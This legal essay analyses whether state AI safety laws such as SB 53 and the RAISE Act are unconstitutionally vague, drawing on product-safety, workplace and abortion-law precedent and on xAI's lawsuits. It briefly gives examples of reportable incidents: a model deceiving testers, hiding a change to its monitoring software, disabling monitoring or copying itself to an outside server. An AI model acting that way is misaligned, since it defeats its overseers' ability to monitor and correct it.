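The comparison with temperature assumes that there is something to measure. Some theories of probability deny this for events that can happen only once. The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises thought that a probability describes how often something happens in a long series of similar events, so a single event does not have one. A company's first release of a particular model is a single event, unlike the spins of a roulette wheel, which a casino can study by the thousands.

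The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that it exists only as a person's degree of belief. A person's beliefs have to be consistent with each other, but two people can be consistent and still disagree. One might put the chance of a catastrophe from Alder, the invented model discussed earlier, at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. On de Finetti's view, neither is mistaken about a hidden fact.

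A developer could combine this view with *Williams* and argue that, if there is no true probability, the state has to prove a fact about Alder's risk that does not exist, not just one that is hard to prove. A judge who chooses between two experts would then be expressing a preference, much like a police officer deciding what counts as annoying. Philosophers who follow Karl Popper would disagree, because they think a physical situation can have a real tendency to produce an outcome even if the situation occurs only once. But they could not measure that tendency for Alder either.

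This argument would also threaten ordinary endangerment laws, since each drunk driver's trip happens only once too. Courts have far more evidence about drunk driving than about AI catastrophes, but that doesn't affect whether a single event can have a probability.

A better reply from defenders is that a court can judge how someone reached an estimate without knowing the true chance. Suppose Alder's developer estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe on the assumption that its filters would stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If the company's own tests had shown that the filters stopped only 60 per cent, 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through, and the same reasoning would give an estimate of about 1 in 2,500. The court could find the first estimate careless without deciding that the second was correct.

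Courts already do something similar with opinions given to investors. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion may still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. If a developer said its model posed little risk, a court could similarly ask which tests the developer ran and whether it ignored a bad result.

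Medical law offers a way to handle disagreement among respected experts. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), which concerned a surgeon's use of a tourniquet during a leg operation, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a doctor is not liable for following a course of treatment supported by a considerable number of respected professionals. A similar rule could protect a developer that used a defensible method to estimate a risk, even if many experts preferred another. But this rule would be harder to apply to AI, because medicine has established professional practices and, as Cotra pointed out, the study of losing control of AI is at an early stage.

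Forecasters' records can't yet fill that gap. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 100 events, roughly ten should happen, and a much higher or lower number suggests poor judgement. This test works badly for rare disasters, because a few hundred releases without a catastrophe, as in the Alder example, do little to show whether a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 was better than one who said 1 in a million.

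The reply about reasonable estimates also fits some AI laws better than others. SB 53 protects statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a court already has to examine how the developer reached its view. The release bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act depended instead on whether an unreasonable risk existed. A court could have read this to mean the risk apparent from the evidence at the time, as in the old homicide cases Holmes cited in *Nash*. A legislature could make that reading explicit by banning a release only if a careful developer with the same evidence would have considered the risk unreasonable.

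## Whether civil penalties, business expertise and proof of knowledge save a risk standard

Current state AI laws penalize companies with fines rather than prison, and most of their duties apply to firms that can afford good lawyers. Courts usually accept looser wording in such laws than in criminal laws that apply to everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a record shop that also sold cannabis pipes.

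### The shop in Hoffman Estates

Flipside sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories in the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois. From May 1978 a village ordinance required a $150 licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A licensed shop had to record the name and address of every customer who bought such an item, and let the police read the list. Each day of violation carried a fine of $10 to $500. Flipside's owner asked what the ordinance covered, and the village attorney advised him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". He removed items including pipes, scales, mirrors and glove stretchers, and then sued.

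Marshall (1982), in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc*, wrote for the Court that the amount of vagueness the Constitution tolerates depends partly on the kind of law. He named four factors:

- Economic regulation faces a looser test. Its subject is often narrow, and businesses have to plan, so a court can expect them to read the rules and ask officials about anything unclear.
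- Civil penalties also loosen the test, because a mistake costs the defendant less.
- A scienter requirement can make up for some vagueness, especially by ensuring that the defendant had notice.
- A threat to constitutional rights such as free speech tightens the test. Marshall called this "perhaps the most important factor".

The ordinance was hard to classify even under this scheme. It imposed only civil fines, but the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal", and Marshall thought its stigma might justify a fairly strict test, since few customers would sign a police register to buy a pipe. The ordinance survived anyway because it plainly covered some of Flipside's stock. The shop sold "roach clips", which the police chief had never seen anyone use except to smoke cannabis, and it displayed a marijuana grower's guide beside its pipes.

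A fine under an AI release ban could carry more stigma than the fine at issue in Flipside, because customers, insurers and investors would learn that a court had found the company exposed the public to an unreasonable risk of mass death. A developer could therefore argue for "quasi-criminal" treatment, although the argument is much weaker for a fine over a late report.

In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on loitering by gang members. Three justices contrasted the ban, a criminal law with no scienter requirement, with a law that "simply regulates business behavior and contains a scienter requirement". The release ban in the first version of New York's RAISE Act is harder to classify because it had only one of those two features. It regulated business behaviour, but the state did not have to prove that the developer knew the risk was unreasonable.

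McCarl (2014) found that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulations, even ones that carry criminal penalties. In *Record Head Corp. v. Sachen* (1982), the Seventh Circuit gave the usual justification, that businesses are more likely to know what the law prohibits and better able to resolve doubts by asking.

That justification only partly fits AI. A frontier developer knows more about its models than any regulator does and has the resources to ask what a law requires, but asking helps only if someone can answer. The village attorney in Hoffman Estates could tell a shopkeeper that roach clips needed a licence. If a developer asked an attorney general whether a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe was "unreasonable", the attorney general might have no better idea than the developer, and might not want to commit the state to a guess.

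Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, criticises the whole scheme because Marshall did not define economic regulation or explain what a court should do when the factors conflict, as they do when a business rule carries a prison sentence. Rice would have courts look directly at how severe the penalty is, then adjust for the people the law governs. A law addressed only to specialists could be less precise, because they share an understanding of its terms. This would help a state that used a technical term with a settled meaning among AI researchers, but it would help less with "material" risk, which has no such meaning.

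### Gorsuch on civil penalties

In his separate opinion in *Dimaya*, the deportation case, Gorsuch argued against tolerating more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. Governments now use civil laws to take people's homes, cancel the professional licences they need to earn a living and confine them indefinitely for treatment. Many of these penalties are harsher than the punishment for a misdemeanour, and some are harsher than that for a felony. If courts apply a strict test because the consequences are severe, Gorsuch reasoned, they should not relax it because a legislature called the penalty civil.

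Kagan's answer was narrower, because she relied only on the gravity of deportation, which the Court had recognised in 1951. Gorsuch could not see why Congress should have to write more clearly to deport someone than to confiscate a citizen's home.

Rice similarly points out that probation and life imprisonment are both "criminal" penalties, while losing custody of one's children is a "civil" one.

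One good reply to Gorsuch is that the severity of a penalty depends on who pays it. A $1 million fine would ruin most people, but it is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company large enough to fall under the main duties in SB 53. A second good reply is that a great deal of ordinary regulation relies on words such as "fair" and "reasonable". If courts applied the criminal vagueness test to all of it, they would have to review rules on electricity prices, advertising and banking that businesses have followed for decades. Gorsuch could answer that he was concerned only with severe penalties, but judges would then have to decide which penalties were severe enough to require the criminal test.

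No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, so lower courts still start from *Hoffman Estates*. His argument would be strongest against a court order that kept a model off the market. Such an order is civil, but it could cost a developer far more than the maximum fine. It also resembles the loss of a business licence, which is one of his examples.

The choice of test may not change the outcome of many cases. The men who challenged their placement on the No Fly List asked for the strictest version, and the government asked for a lenient one. The Ninth Circuit assumed, without deciding, that a strict test applied, and it upheld the list's criteria anyway.

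### Coffee pots and burning dehumidifiers

American companies already have to judge risks under a law with real penalties. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers and sellers to report possibly dangerous products "immediately" to a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The duty applies when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard" or that it creates "an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death".

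In *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, a maker of coffee machines argued that this was too vague. The handles on its glass coffee pots kept breaking. By May 2009 the company had at least 60 complaints, some of them about burns, and an engineer had examined a broken pot and found cracked plastic around the screw. The company made its supplier redesign the handle and scrap the old stock, but planned to keep selling the old pots it already had. In June the Commission wrote to warn the company that it might have a duty to report. The company did not report until April 2012, after customers had sued. By then it knew of about 1,600 broken handles, 66 burns and three cuts.

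The company said that anything "could" be a hazard, so an envelope maker would have to report paper cuts in case a haemophiliac bought one. The judge thought this argument bordered on frivolous. The statute and the Commission's regulations listed what to consider, including the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold, and the number and severity of injuries. For a company that was still unsure, the judge wrote, "when in doubt, report", by which he meant concrete doubt arising from those factors, not "existential doubt". He also quoted the concession in *Johnson* about real-world conduct.

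The company had a better argument about fair notice. The Commission had investigated another of its coffee machines after 531 failures and 45 burns, some of them second-degree, and closed the case without finding a substantial hazard, so the company questioned why milder burns would require a report. The judge answered that tests on the earlier machine had suggested it was unlikely to injure anyone, and that users probably would not be standing close when it failed, whereas someone pouring coffee is holding the pot. The judge added that the duty to report begins well before the Commission would call something a hazard. Fewer than one in five ordinary reports leads the Commission to that conclusion.

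The second answer helps a state defend the incident reports SB 53 requires. A company can have to report a danger that turns out not to exist, because the report's purpose is to let the agency check. The judge thought it fair to put this burden on the manufacturer because it had the most information. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI developer whose unreleased model has hidden a change to its monitoring software, since outsiders may have no way to find out except through the developer's report.

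The company also argued that the stricter test for speech should apply, because a duty to report is compelled speech. The judge rejected this because governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech. AI developers may make the same argument about the frameworks and risk assessments they have to publish. Their argument could be stronger, because a published view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe is closer to public debate than a confidential report about a coffee pot.

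*Spectrum Brands* was a civil case. The first executives convicted of a crime under the same duty were Simon Chu and Charley Loh, part-owners of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent company. According to their indictment, both men saw a customer's video of a burning dehumidifier in July 2012. The Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* states that by that September they had several reports that the machines could catch fire, as well as tests showing defects. It also states that they knew they had to tell the Commission immediately. They did not tell the Commission for at least six months, and they kept selling the machines. Prosecutors counted 285,596 sold in the first four months of 2013. Later recall notices linked the wider group of Gree dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

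In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the Commission, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors wanted ten years in prison and the defence wanted probation, and in June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) reports that she called probation "unacceptable". Loh's lawyer blamed the Chinese parent company for pressing Loh to delay the recall, but Fischer found that the two men had put their own finances and reputations ahead of customers' safety. Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025) reports that the court did not hold them responsible for fires that happened before they were sure of the danger.

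Neither Arnold & Porter nor the Justice Department mentions a ruling on vagueness in the case, and the disputes at sentencing were about money, victims and who had led the scheme. A vagueness argument would have been difficult because the crime requires a "knowing and willful" failure to report, and the government's evidence was that both men recognised the danger and the duty. Cooley reports that both have appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit. *Landmark Product Safety Conviction Faces 9th Circ. Appeal* (Capriel, 2025) dates one of the appeals to 24 June 2025. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

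Complaints, injuries and laboratory tests made it possible to judge the risk in both cases. A company can count broken handles, divide by the number of pots sold and see whether the rate is rising. The Commission can sometimes act before anyone is hurt, because a test can reproduce the accident. Buchalter's *Product Liability Insider* (2026) describes the Commission using its power over any "imminent and unreasonable risk", reportedly for the first time since 1987, against products that the agency says can catch fire within minutes when run dry.

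AI developers have similar records for small failures. They can count how often a model deceives its testers or how many dangerous requests get past its filters. But they have no record comparable to the 450 fires, and they cannot safely stage a catastrophe as a test. The product cases therefore support a duty to report warning signs much better than they support a duty to judge correctly how likely a catastrophe is.

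### Recognised hazards at work

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 comes closer to a general ban on danger. It requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are "causing or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm". This general duty covers dangers that no specific rule addresses. The government enforces it only with civil penalties, because the Act allows prison for a wilful violation that kills a worker only if the employer broke a specific rule.

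Employers have often complained that the duty does not tell them what to do. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave an early answer in *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973). A construction foreman was riding on the running board of a loader when it went off a ramp and killed him. The court accepted that riding on the machine was a recognised hazard. A hazard counted as recognised if it was common knowledge among safety experts familiar with the industry, so an employer could not avoid the duty by being ignorant of what those experts knew.

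But the court threw out the penalty, because the government had not shown what else the company should have done to stop its workers from riding on machines. Officials would have to name the steps an employer should have taken, and prove that those steps were feasible and would probably have helped. The court expected this to make enforcement more even-handed. The requirement resembles the one that saved the rule on dangerous cargo in *Boyce Motor Lines*, where the government had to prove that a safer route existed.

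The judges also read "likely" broadly. They were willing to defer to officials who found a hazard likely to cause serious harm, unless the harm would take "a freakish or utterly implausible concurrence of circumstances". A legislator worried about rare AI disasters would prefer this to the reading in the LabMD case, where another court thought that "likely" could not include a low probability. But the workplace reading sets a very low threshold and leaves much of the judgement to officials.

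The same court considered vagueness directly in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014). In 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum seized a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, after a show and drowned her. The government said that SeaWorld should have kept trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance during performances, and the resulting fine was $7,000. SeaWorld argued that it had no notice that the law required this, because its training methods were meant to make the whales safe to work with.

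The court disagreed by two votes to one. SeaWorld knew that Tilikum had been involved in an earlier trainer's death, its own records described attacks by other whales, and it already had special precautions for him. It could have expected the government to require the kind of measures it had itself adopted after earlier incidents. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented because he thought that the danger was part of the show, as in American football or motor racing, and that the labour department should not regulate it.

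Courts use an industry's custom and experience to decide what an employer's general duty requires. They ask whether a reasonably prudent employer in the same business would have known that a precaution was necessary, and they usually get the answer from trade manuals, safety managers and the company's own past practice.

Several AI developers publish frameworks that name biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers, so they could hardly deny that those hazards are recognised. A law would give better notice if it prohibited releasing a model without the precautions that its developer, or most of its competitors, already considered necessary, rather than prohibiting "unreasonable risk". However, custom is harder to establish among a handful of frontier developers than among thousands of construction firms. If three companies use a safeguard and two do not, it is hard to call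 either practice the custom of the industry. A rule based on custom could also discourage a company from adopting precautions that a court might later hold against it, and it would not help if the whole industry was too optimistic.

### Doctors and the risk of death

Doctors estimate the chance of death or serious injury every day, and under some laws that estimate can determine whether they go to prison. In *United States v. Vuitch* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a District of Columbia law that banned abortions unless they were "necessary for the preservation of the mother's life or health". It held that the prosecution had to prove that an abortion was not necessary. It also thought the standard was clear enough, because doctors routinely decide whether a patient's health requires an operation.

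The Court took a different view of a Pennsylvania law in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). Before performing an abortion, a doctor had to determine whether the fetus was viable (able to survive outside the womb). If it was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable", the doctor had to use the technique most likely to save it, unless the woman's life or health required a different one. A doctor who broke the rule faced the same liability as for harming a child.

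Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for six justices, found the law unclear in several ways. "May be viable" seemed to mean something other than "viable", but the law did not explain the difference. It did not say whether the doctor's own honest judgement was enough or whether other experts could overrule it. Nor did it say whether the doctor could accept any extra risk to the woman to improve the fetus's chances.

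Blackmun's discussion of probability is the part most relevant to AI. Viability depends on the fetus's age and weight, the woman's health, the quality of the hospital and other things that doctors can measure only roughly. Doctors disagreed about what chance of survival made a fetus viable, and some refused to give a number. Experts were therefore likely to disagree about particular cases. Because the law punished a wrong answer regardless of fault, Blackmun called it "a trap for those who act in good faith".

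A release ban without scienter invites the same criticism. Experts disagree about the probability and about how much risk is too much, and an honest developer can be liable for getting either wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Pennsylvania's law carried criminal penalties and, in 1979, burdened a constitutional right to abortion that the Court abolished in 2022. A state would say that nobody has a constitutional right to release an AI model, though developers may claim one under the First Amendment. Blackmun also objected to expert disagreement combined with liability without fault, and did not rule that disagreement alone makes a law vague.

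Since 2022 many states have banned most abortions, with exceptions that depend on a doctor's view of the danger to the patient. Courts have reached different conclusions about these exceptions, depending largely on whose judgement of the danger counts.

Idaho's ban allowed an abortion if the doctor decided, "in his good faith medical judgment", that it was necessary to prevent the patient's death. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld it in 2023, reading the words to protect the individual doctor's sincere judgement without requiring certainty or any particular degree of immediacy. Doctors still complained that they did not know how sick a patient had to be. In 2025 an Idaho trial judge ruled that a "non-negligible" risk of dying sooner was enough, even if death was neither imminent nor assured.

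Texas's abortion exception requires "reasonable medical judgment", and a doctor who gets it wrong can go to prison for life. In *State v. Zurawski* (2024), the Texas Supreme Court refused to replace this standard with a good-faith test. But it said that doctors did not have to wait until a patient was about to die, and that prosecutors would have to prove that no reasonable doctor would have reached the same conclusion. This deals with much of the problem in *Colautti*, since a genuine disagreement among competent doctors should end in acquittal.

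North Dakota also applies a reasonable medical judgment standard to abortions meant to prevent death or a "serious health risk". A trial judge struck down its ban as vague in 2024. In November 2025, three of the state supreme court's five justices agreed with him, but the ban survived because the state's constitution requires four votes to strike down a law. Federal appeals courts had split over similar wording in the 1990s. The Sixth Circuit struck down an Ohio exception because doctors who acted in good faith could be punished if other experts considered them unreasonable. The Seventh Circuit upheld an objective standard in Wisconsin because doctors already work under one in malpractice law.

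The disagreement is striking because doctors have good evidence about risk. A doctor whose patient's waters have broken far too early can examine her, consult colleagues and look up what happened to other women in the same condition. If three of five judges can find a risk standard too vague for doctors, judges might be at least as sympathetic to an AI developer who has no comparable cases to look up.

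Two differences favour the state in an AI case, however. The doctor faces prison, whereas the developer faces a fine. The doctor also may have no safe option, because waiting may kill the patient and acting may be a crime. A developer in doubt can usually postpone a release, run more tests or add safeguards. Delay may be very expensive and deprive people of a useful product, but it seldom creates an emergency.

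AI risk assessment also lacks an established profession like the one that makes "reasonable medical judgment" workable. Doctors share training, licensing and a body of published practice, so a jury can ask what a competent doctor would have done. No licence exists for judging catastrophic risk from AI. A court could ask what a careful evaluator would have concluded, but it would find it harder to decide who was qualified to answer.

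### What the developer has to know

These cases suggest that a scienter requirement could cure vagueness, and legislators could add one to a release ban with the word "knowingly". Its effect would depend on what the developer has to know. Suppose Alder, the invented model with the borderline test results, were released under a law that punished a company that "knowingly released a model that posed an unreasonable risk".

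If the company only has to know that it released Alder, the knowledge requirement adds nothing, since nobody releases a model by accident. If it has to know the facts that made Alder dangerous, it is not liable for flaws it never discovered, but it could still lose after an honest misjudgement because it knew the test results and thought them less alarming than the court did. *Nash* allows this, but *Colautti* shows why a court might be uneasy about it. If the company has to know that the risk was unreasonable, an honest mistake is a complete defence. The state would then need something like the evidence against Chu and Loh, such as an email in which a manager admitted that the model was too dangerous to release.

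The last version gives the fairest notice but probably the least safety, because a company that had convinced itself its model was harmless would be better protected than one whose staff wrote down their doubts. Legislators can reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The product safety law goes further for civil penalties, where a company "knowingly" breaks the rules if a reasonable person exercising due care would have known what it was doing. That covers companies that convinced themselves there was no danger, but it again requires a judgement about what was reasonable.

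Scienter also has little effect on arbitrary enforcement. It limits which defendants the state can convict, but it gives an attorney general no guidance on which of five similar releases to investigate. It also cannot supply a standard that the law lacks. If the law in *L. Cohen Grocery* had banned "knowingly" charging an unreasonable price, grocers still would not have known how much they could charge for sugar. In a related criticism of *Hoffman Estates*, Rice says that a scienter requirement can narrow a law, as other wording can, but he sees no reason why it should change how much clarity the Constitution requires.

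Good-faith defences involve the same compromise as the medical exceptions. Idaho protects a doctor whose judgment was sincere, while Texas protects a doctor if some reasonable doctor could have agreed. SB 53's exception for statements about catastrophic risk requires a developer to be both sincere and reasonable. That is less protection than either medical test gives alone, though a civil fine for a misleading statement is a much smaller threat than prison. A release ban could instead follow Texas and apply only if no reasonable developer with the same evidence would have released the model. The state would then lose most close cases, which is a serious drawback if those are the cases it is worried about.

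Official guidance can tell companies what to do before they act, which scienter cannot. In *Hoffman Estates* the Supreme Court noted that regulations will often be enough to clarify an uncertain economic rule. In the product safety rules, for example, "immediately" could mean anything from an hour to a month, so the Commission defined it as within 24 hours of obtaining the necessary information. A company unsure whether it must report may investigate first, and the Commission presumes that ten working days are enough unless the company shows it needed longer.

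An agency could also issue guidance on the most uncertain duty in SB 53, which is to report deception that shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. It might publish examples, such as a model that disables its monitoring on two separate occasions or copies itself to an outside server, and promise not to penalise a company that reports too much. Such guidance would also restrain enforcers if it bound them. The Texas Medical Board, for example, issued rules on the state's abortion exception in 2024, but it has no authority over the local prosecutors who bring criminal cases.

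Guidance helps less in settling how much risk is too much. If a regulator announced a limit of 1 in 1,000, developers would find it just as hard to estimate their risk as if the number were in the statute. The regulator would also have made a policy choice that, under the vagueness cases, generally belongs to the legislature.

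## Who can challenge an AI law for vagueness, and how the first challenges have gone

A developer that finds an AI law too vague can wait until the state tries to fine it, then raise vagueness as a defence. It can also sue first and ask a federal court to block the law. Suing first avoids the risk of a penalty, but the court then has no violation to examine, so the developer will often have to argue that the law itself is vague, which is called a facial challenge. Judges disagree about when such a challenge can succeed.

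### Whether one clear case saves a law

Flipside, the record shop in *Hoffman Estates*, sued before the village had enforced its ordinance on drug accessories. Marshall wrote that, free speech aside, a shop suing that early had to show that the ordinance was vague in all its applications. If the ordinance clearly covered something the shop did, the shop could not complain that it was unclear for other people. Flipside lost because the ordinance plainly covered the roach clips it sold, even if it was unclear whether mirrors or scales were covered.

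In his *Johnson* dissent, Alito objected that the majority had abandoned this rule, since the residual clause clearly covered at least some crimes. Scalia relied on *L. Cohen Grocery* to reject the rule. He called it a tautology, because once a court finds a law too vague, the law is by definition vague in every application.

Scalia did not say whether someone whose own conduct a law clearly covers may challenge it for being unclear to others, and lower courts have divided over how much of *Hoffman Estates* still applies. In *Manning v. Caldwell* (2019), the full Fourth Circuit let a group of homeless alcoholics challenge a Virginia law on "habitual drunkards". It relied on *Johnson* for the point that a law can be void even if it clearly covers some people. In *United States v. Cook* (2020), the Seventh Circuit accepted that a law no longer has to be vague in every application to be void,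 but held that a regular marijuana user could not challenge the federal ban on gun possession by drug users because the ban clearly covered him. The Fourth Circuit ruled the same way on a similar defendant in 2022. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, treated *Johnson* and *Dimaya* as exceptions in *Kashem*, the No Fly List case. It said that someone who loses an as-applied challenge generally cannot bring a facial one.

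The disagreement matters most to a company with a weak case on its own facts. Suppose a release ban on "unreasonable risk" applies to two models from different developers. One is Alder, the invented model with borderline test results. The other helped nearly every volunteer solve a weapons-related problem before its developer released it without filters. Alder's developer can argue under either view that the law gave it no notice. The other developer can win only if courts let a company that the law clearly covers argue that the law is unclear about Alder.

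Marshall's explanation for his rule narrows the gap between the two views. He reasoned that a law vague in all its applications sets no standard at all, so there is no conduct it clearly covers. On that reasoning, even a grocer who charged ten times the usual price for sugar might have been able to challenge the Lever Act. The developer of the unfiltered model would have to show that "unreasonable risk" also sets no standard, which is difficult because juries have long applied the phrase in negligence cases.

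Developers might try to avoid the rule by arguing that publishing a model or a safety plan is speech, because courts are more willing to hear facial challenges to laws that restrict speech. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a ban on giving expert advice and training to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court held that even a speaker cannot win a vagueness claim if the law clearly covers what they want to say.

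### Suing before anyone enforces the law

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company that has not yet faced enforcement usually has to show that it intends to do something the law arguably forbids and that it faces a credible threat of enforcement. This leaves little room for a vagueness claim, because the company has no standing if the law obviously doesn't apply to its plans, and it may lose under the rule on clearly covered conduct if the law obviously does.

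Disclosure laws make standing fairly easy to establish, because every covered developer has to publish something. The AI company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data, and posted a short disclosure the next day. California argued that xAI lacked standing. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had complied only in part, clearly did not want to disclose more, and could not get the state to rule enforcement out.

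A developer challenging a release ban would be in a more awkward position, because it would have to tell the court that it planned to release a model the attorney general might consider unreasonably dangerous, and its customers and insurers could read the complaint. A company challenging SB 53's duty to report deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" would have a similar problem. Its best evidence that the duty is unclear would be a real incident it did not know how to classify, but describing that incident in court would give the state much of what a report would have contained.

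A court may also decide that a challenge has come too early. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a trade association of internet companies challenged a California law on addictive social media feeds for children. The court would not yet decide the association's facial challenge to the age-check provisions, partly because companies might be able to check ages in the background without asking users for information.

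Companies that sue early usually ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the case continues. To get one, a company has to show that it is likely to win, so the decision to grant or refuse the injunction doesn't settle whether the law is valid. Even a company that wins a facial challenge may at first protect only itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably cannot issue injunctions that go further than the plaintiffs need, so other developers might have to rely on the company's win as a precedent.

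### Describing a dataset in California

AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether any of it is copyrighted, and when the developer collected it. xAI mainly objects that this would reveal trade secrets, but it also claims the law is vague.

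In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI complained that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", so a dataset could be a single collection downloaded from a website or everything publicly available on the internet. xAI said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages, or whether a simple yes or no was enough on copyright. The summary also had to include the twelve topics but was "not limited to" them. The law referred in one place to data used to train a model and in another to data used to develop it, which xAI said was a much larger category.

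Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI an injunction against California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He accepted that "high-level summary" might be unclear on its own, but thought the law's list of topics made up for this. He reasoned that if a law with no list of factors can be clear enough, a law with an incomplete list probably can be too. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and had not alleged that the word was ambiguous within the industry.

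Bernal left the difference between training and development data for later, when the parties could produce evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses the terms. He declined to answer xAI's question about whether the law covered systems that a developer licensed from someone else, because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. xAI had argued in its January motion that the law was vague both on its face and as applied, but Bernal treated the claim as an as-applied challenge, so xAI could only challenge vagueness that affected it.

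The dispute was about how much a company had to write, and none of the disputed terms concerned likelihood. A state defending SB 53 could still adapt Bernal's point about "dataset". Large AI developers use the phrase "catastrophic risk" in their own safety plans, so they would struggle to argue that they don't know what it means. But this would not answer a complaint about the threshold, because a company can use the phrase without knowing how likely a disaster has to be before the risk is "material".

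xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed in July supporting transparency about generative AI. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

### Colorado's discrimination law and Minnesota's image law

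Colorado's SB 24-205 looks more like a risk law. It requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for example when software helps choose tenants, borrowers or job applicants. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company calls the law vague because it does not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". xAI also argues that the vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement, since only the attorney general can enforce the law.

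None of those three terms requires an estimate of how likely something is. The law calls a system "high-risk" if it plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. A company can usually tell whether its software does that without forecasting any harm. "Algorithmic discrimination" describes the harm, and "historical discrimination" is part of an exception that lets companies treat groups differently to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The law does contain a risk standard, which requires developers to take reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination, but Mealey's does not list that phrase.

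The Justice Department (2026) intervened on xAI's side on 24 April with a different argument. It argues that the law violates equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in results between groups but permits discrimination that promotes diversity. This argument depends on the law having a fairly clear meaning, since the department has to say what the law requires in order to call it discriminatory. If the court struck the law down on equal protection grounds, it might never decide whether the law was vague.

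Colorado agreed to a pause, which a magistrate judge ordered on 27 April. Under the terms, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The pause also covers any law Colorado passed in the same legislative session to replace or amend SB 24-205. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state finishes the rules implementing whichever law applies. By mid-November the docket showed no such request, and the only new entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The court has therefore not ruled on vagueness, and because the parties agreed to the pause, it doesn't show that a judge thought xAI was likely to win.

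In July xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports xAI's main complaints that the law covers images whose subjects consented to them, defines "intimate part" to include body parts people routinely show in public, and does not protect companies that try in good faith to stop users making such images. Each violation carries a penalty of $500,000.

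These are complaints about the law's breadth and severity, and no vagueness claim appears in the story. A definition that clearly includes too many body parts is broad, not vague. The disputed words also concern what an image shows, not how likely a harm is. If xAI did claim vagueness, the lack of a good-faith defence would matter, because an honest company could be liable for guessing wrongly about an unclear definition.

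### Harm to children

The lawsuit closest to a dispute about AI risk challenges a general law about websites and apps, California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022, applies to online services that children are likely to use. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. A federal trial judge has twice blocked the whole law, and the Ninth Circuit has twice decided that she blocked too much of it.

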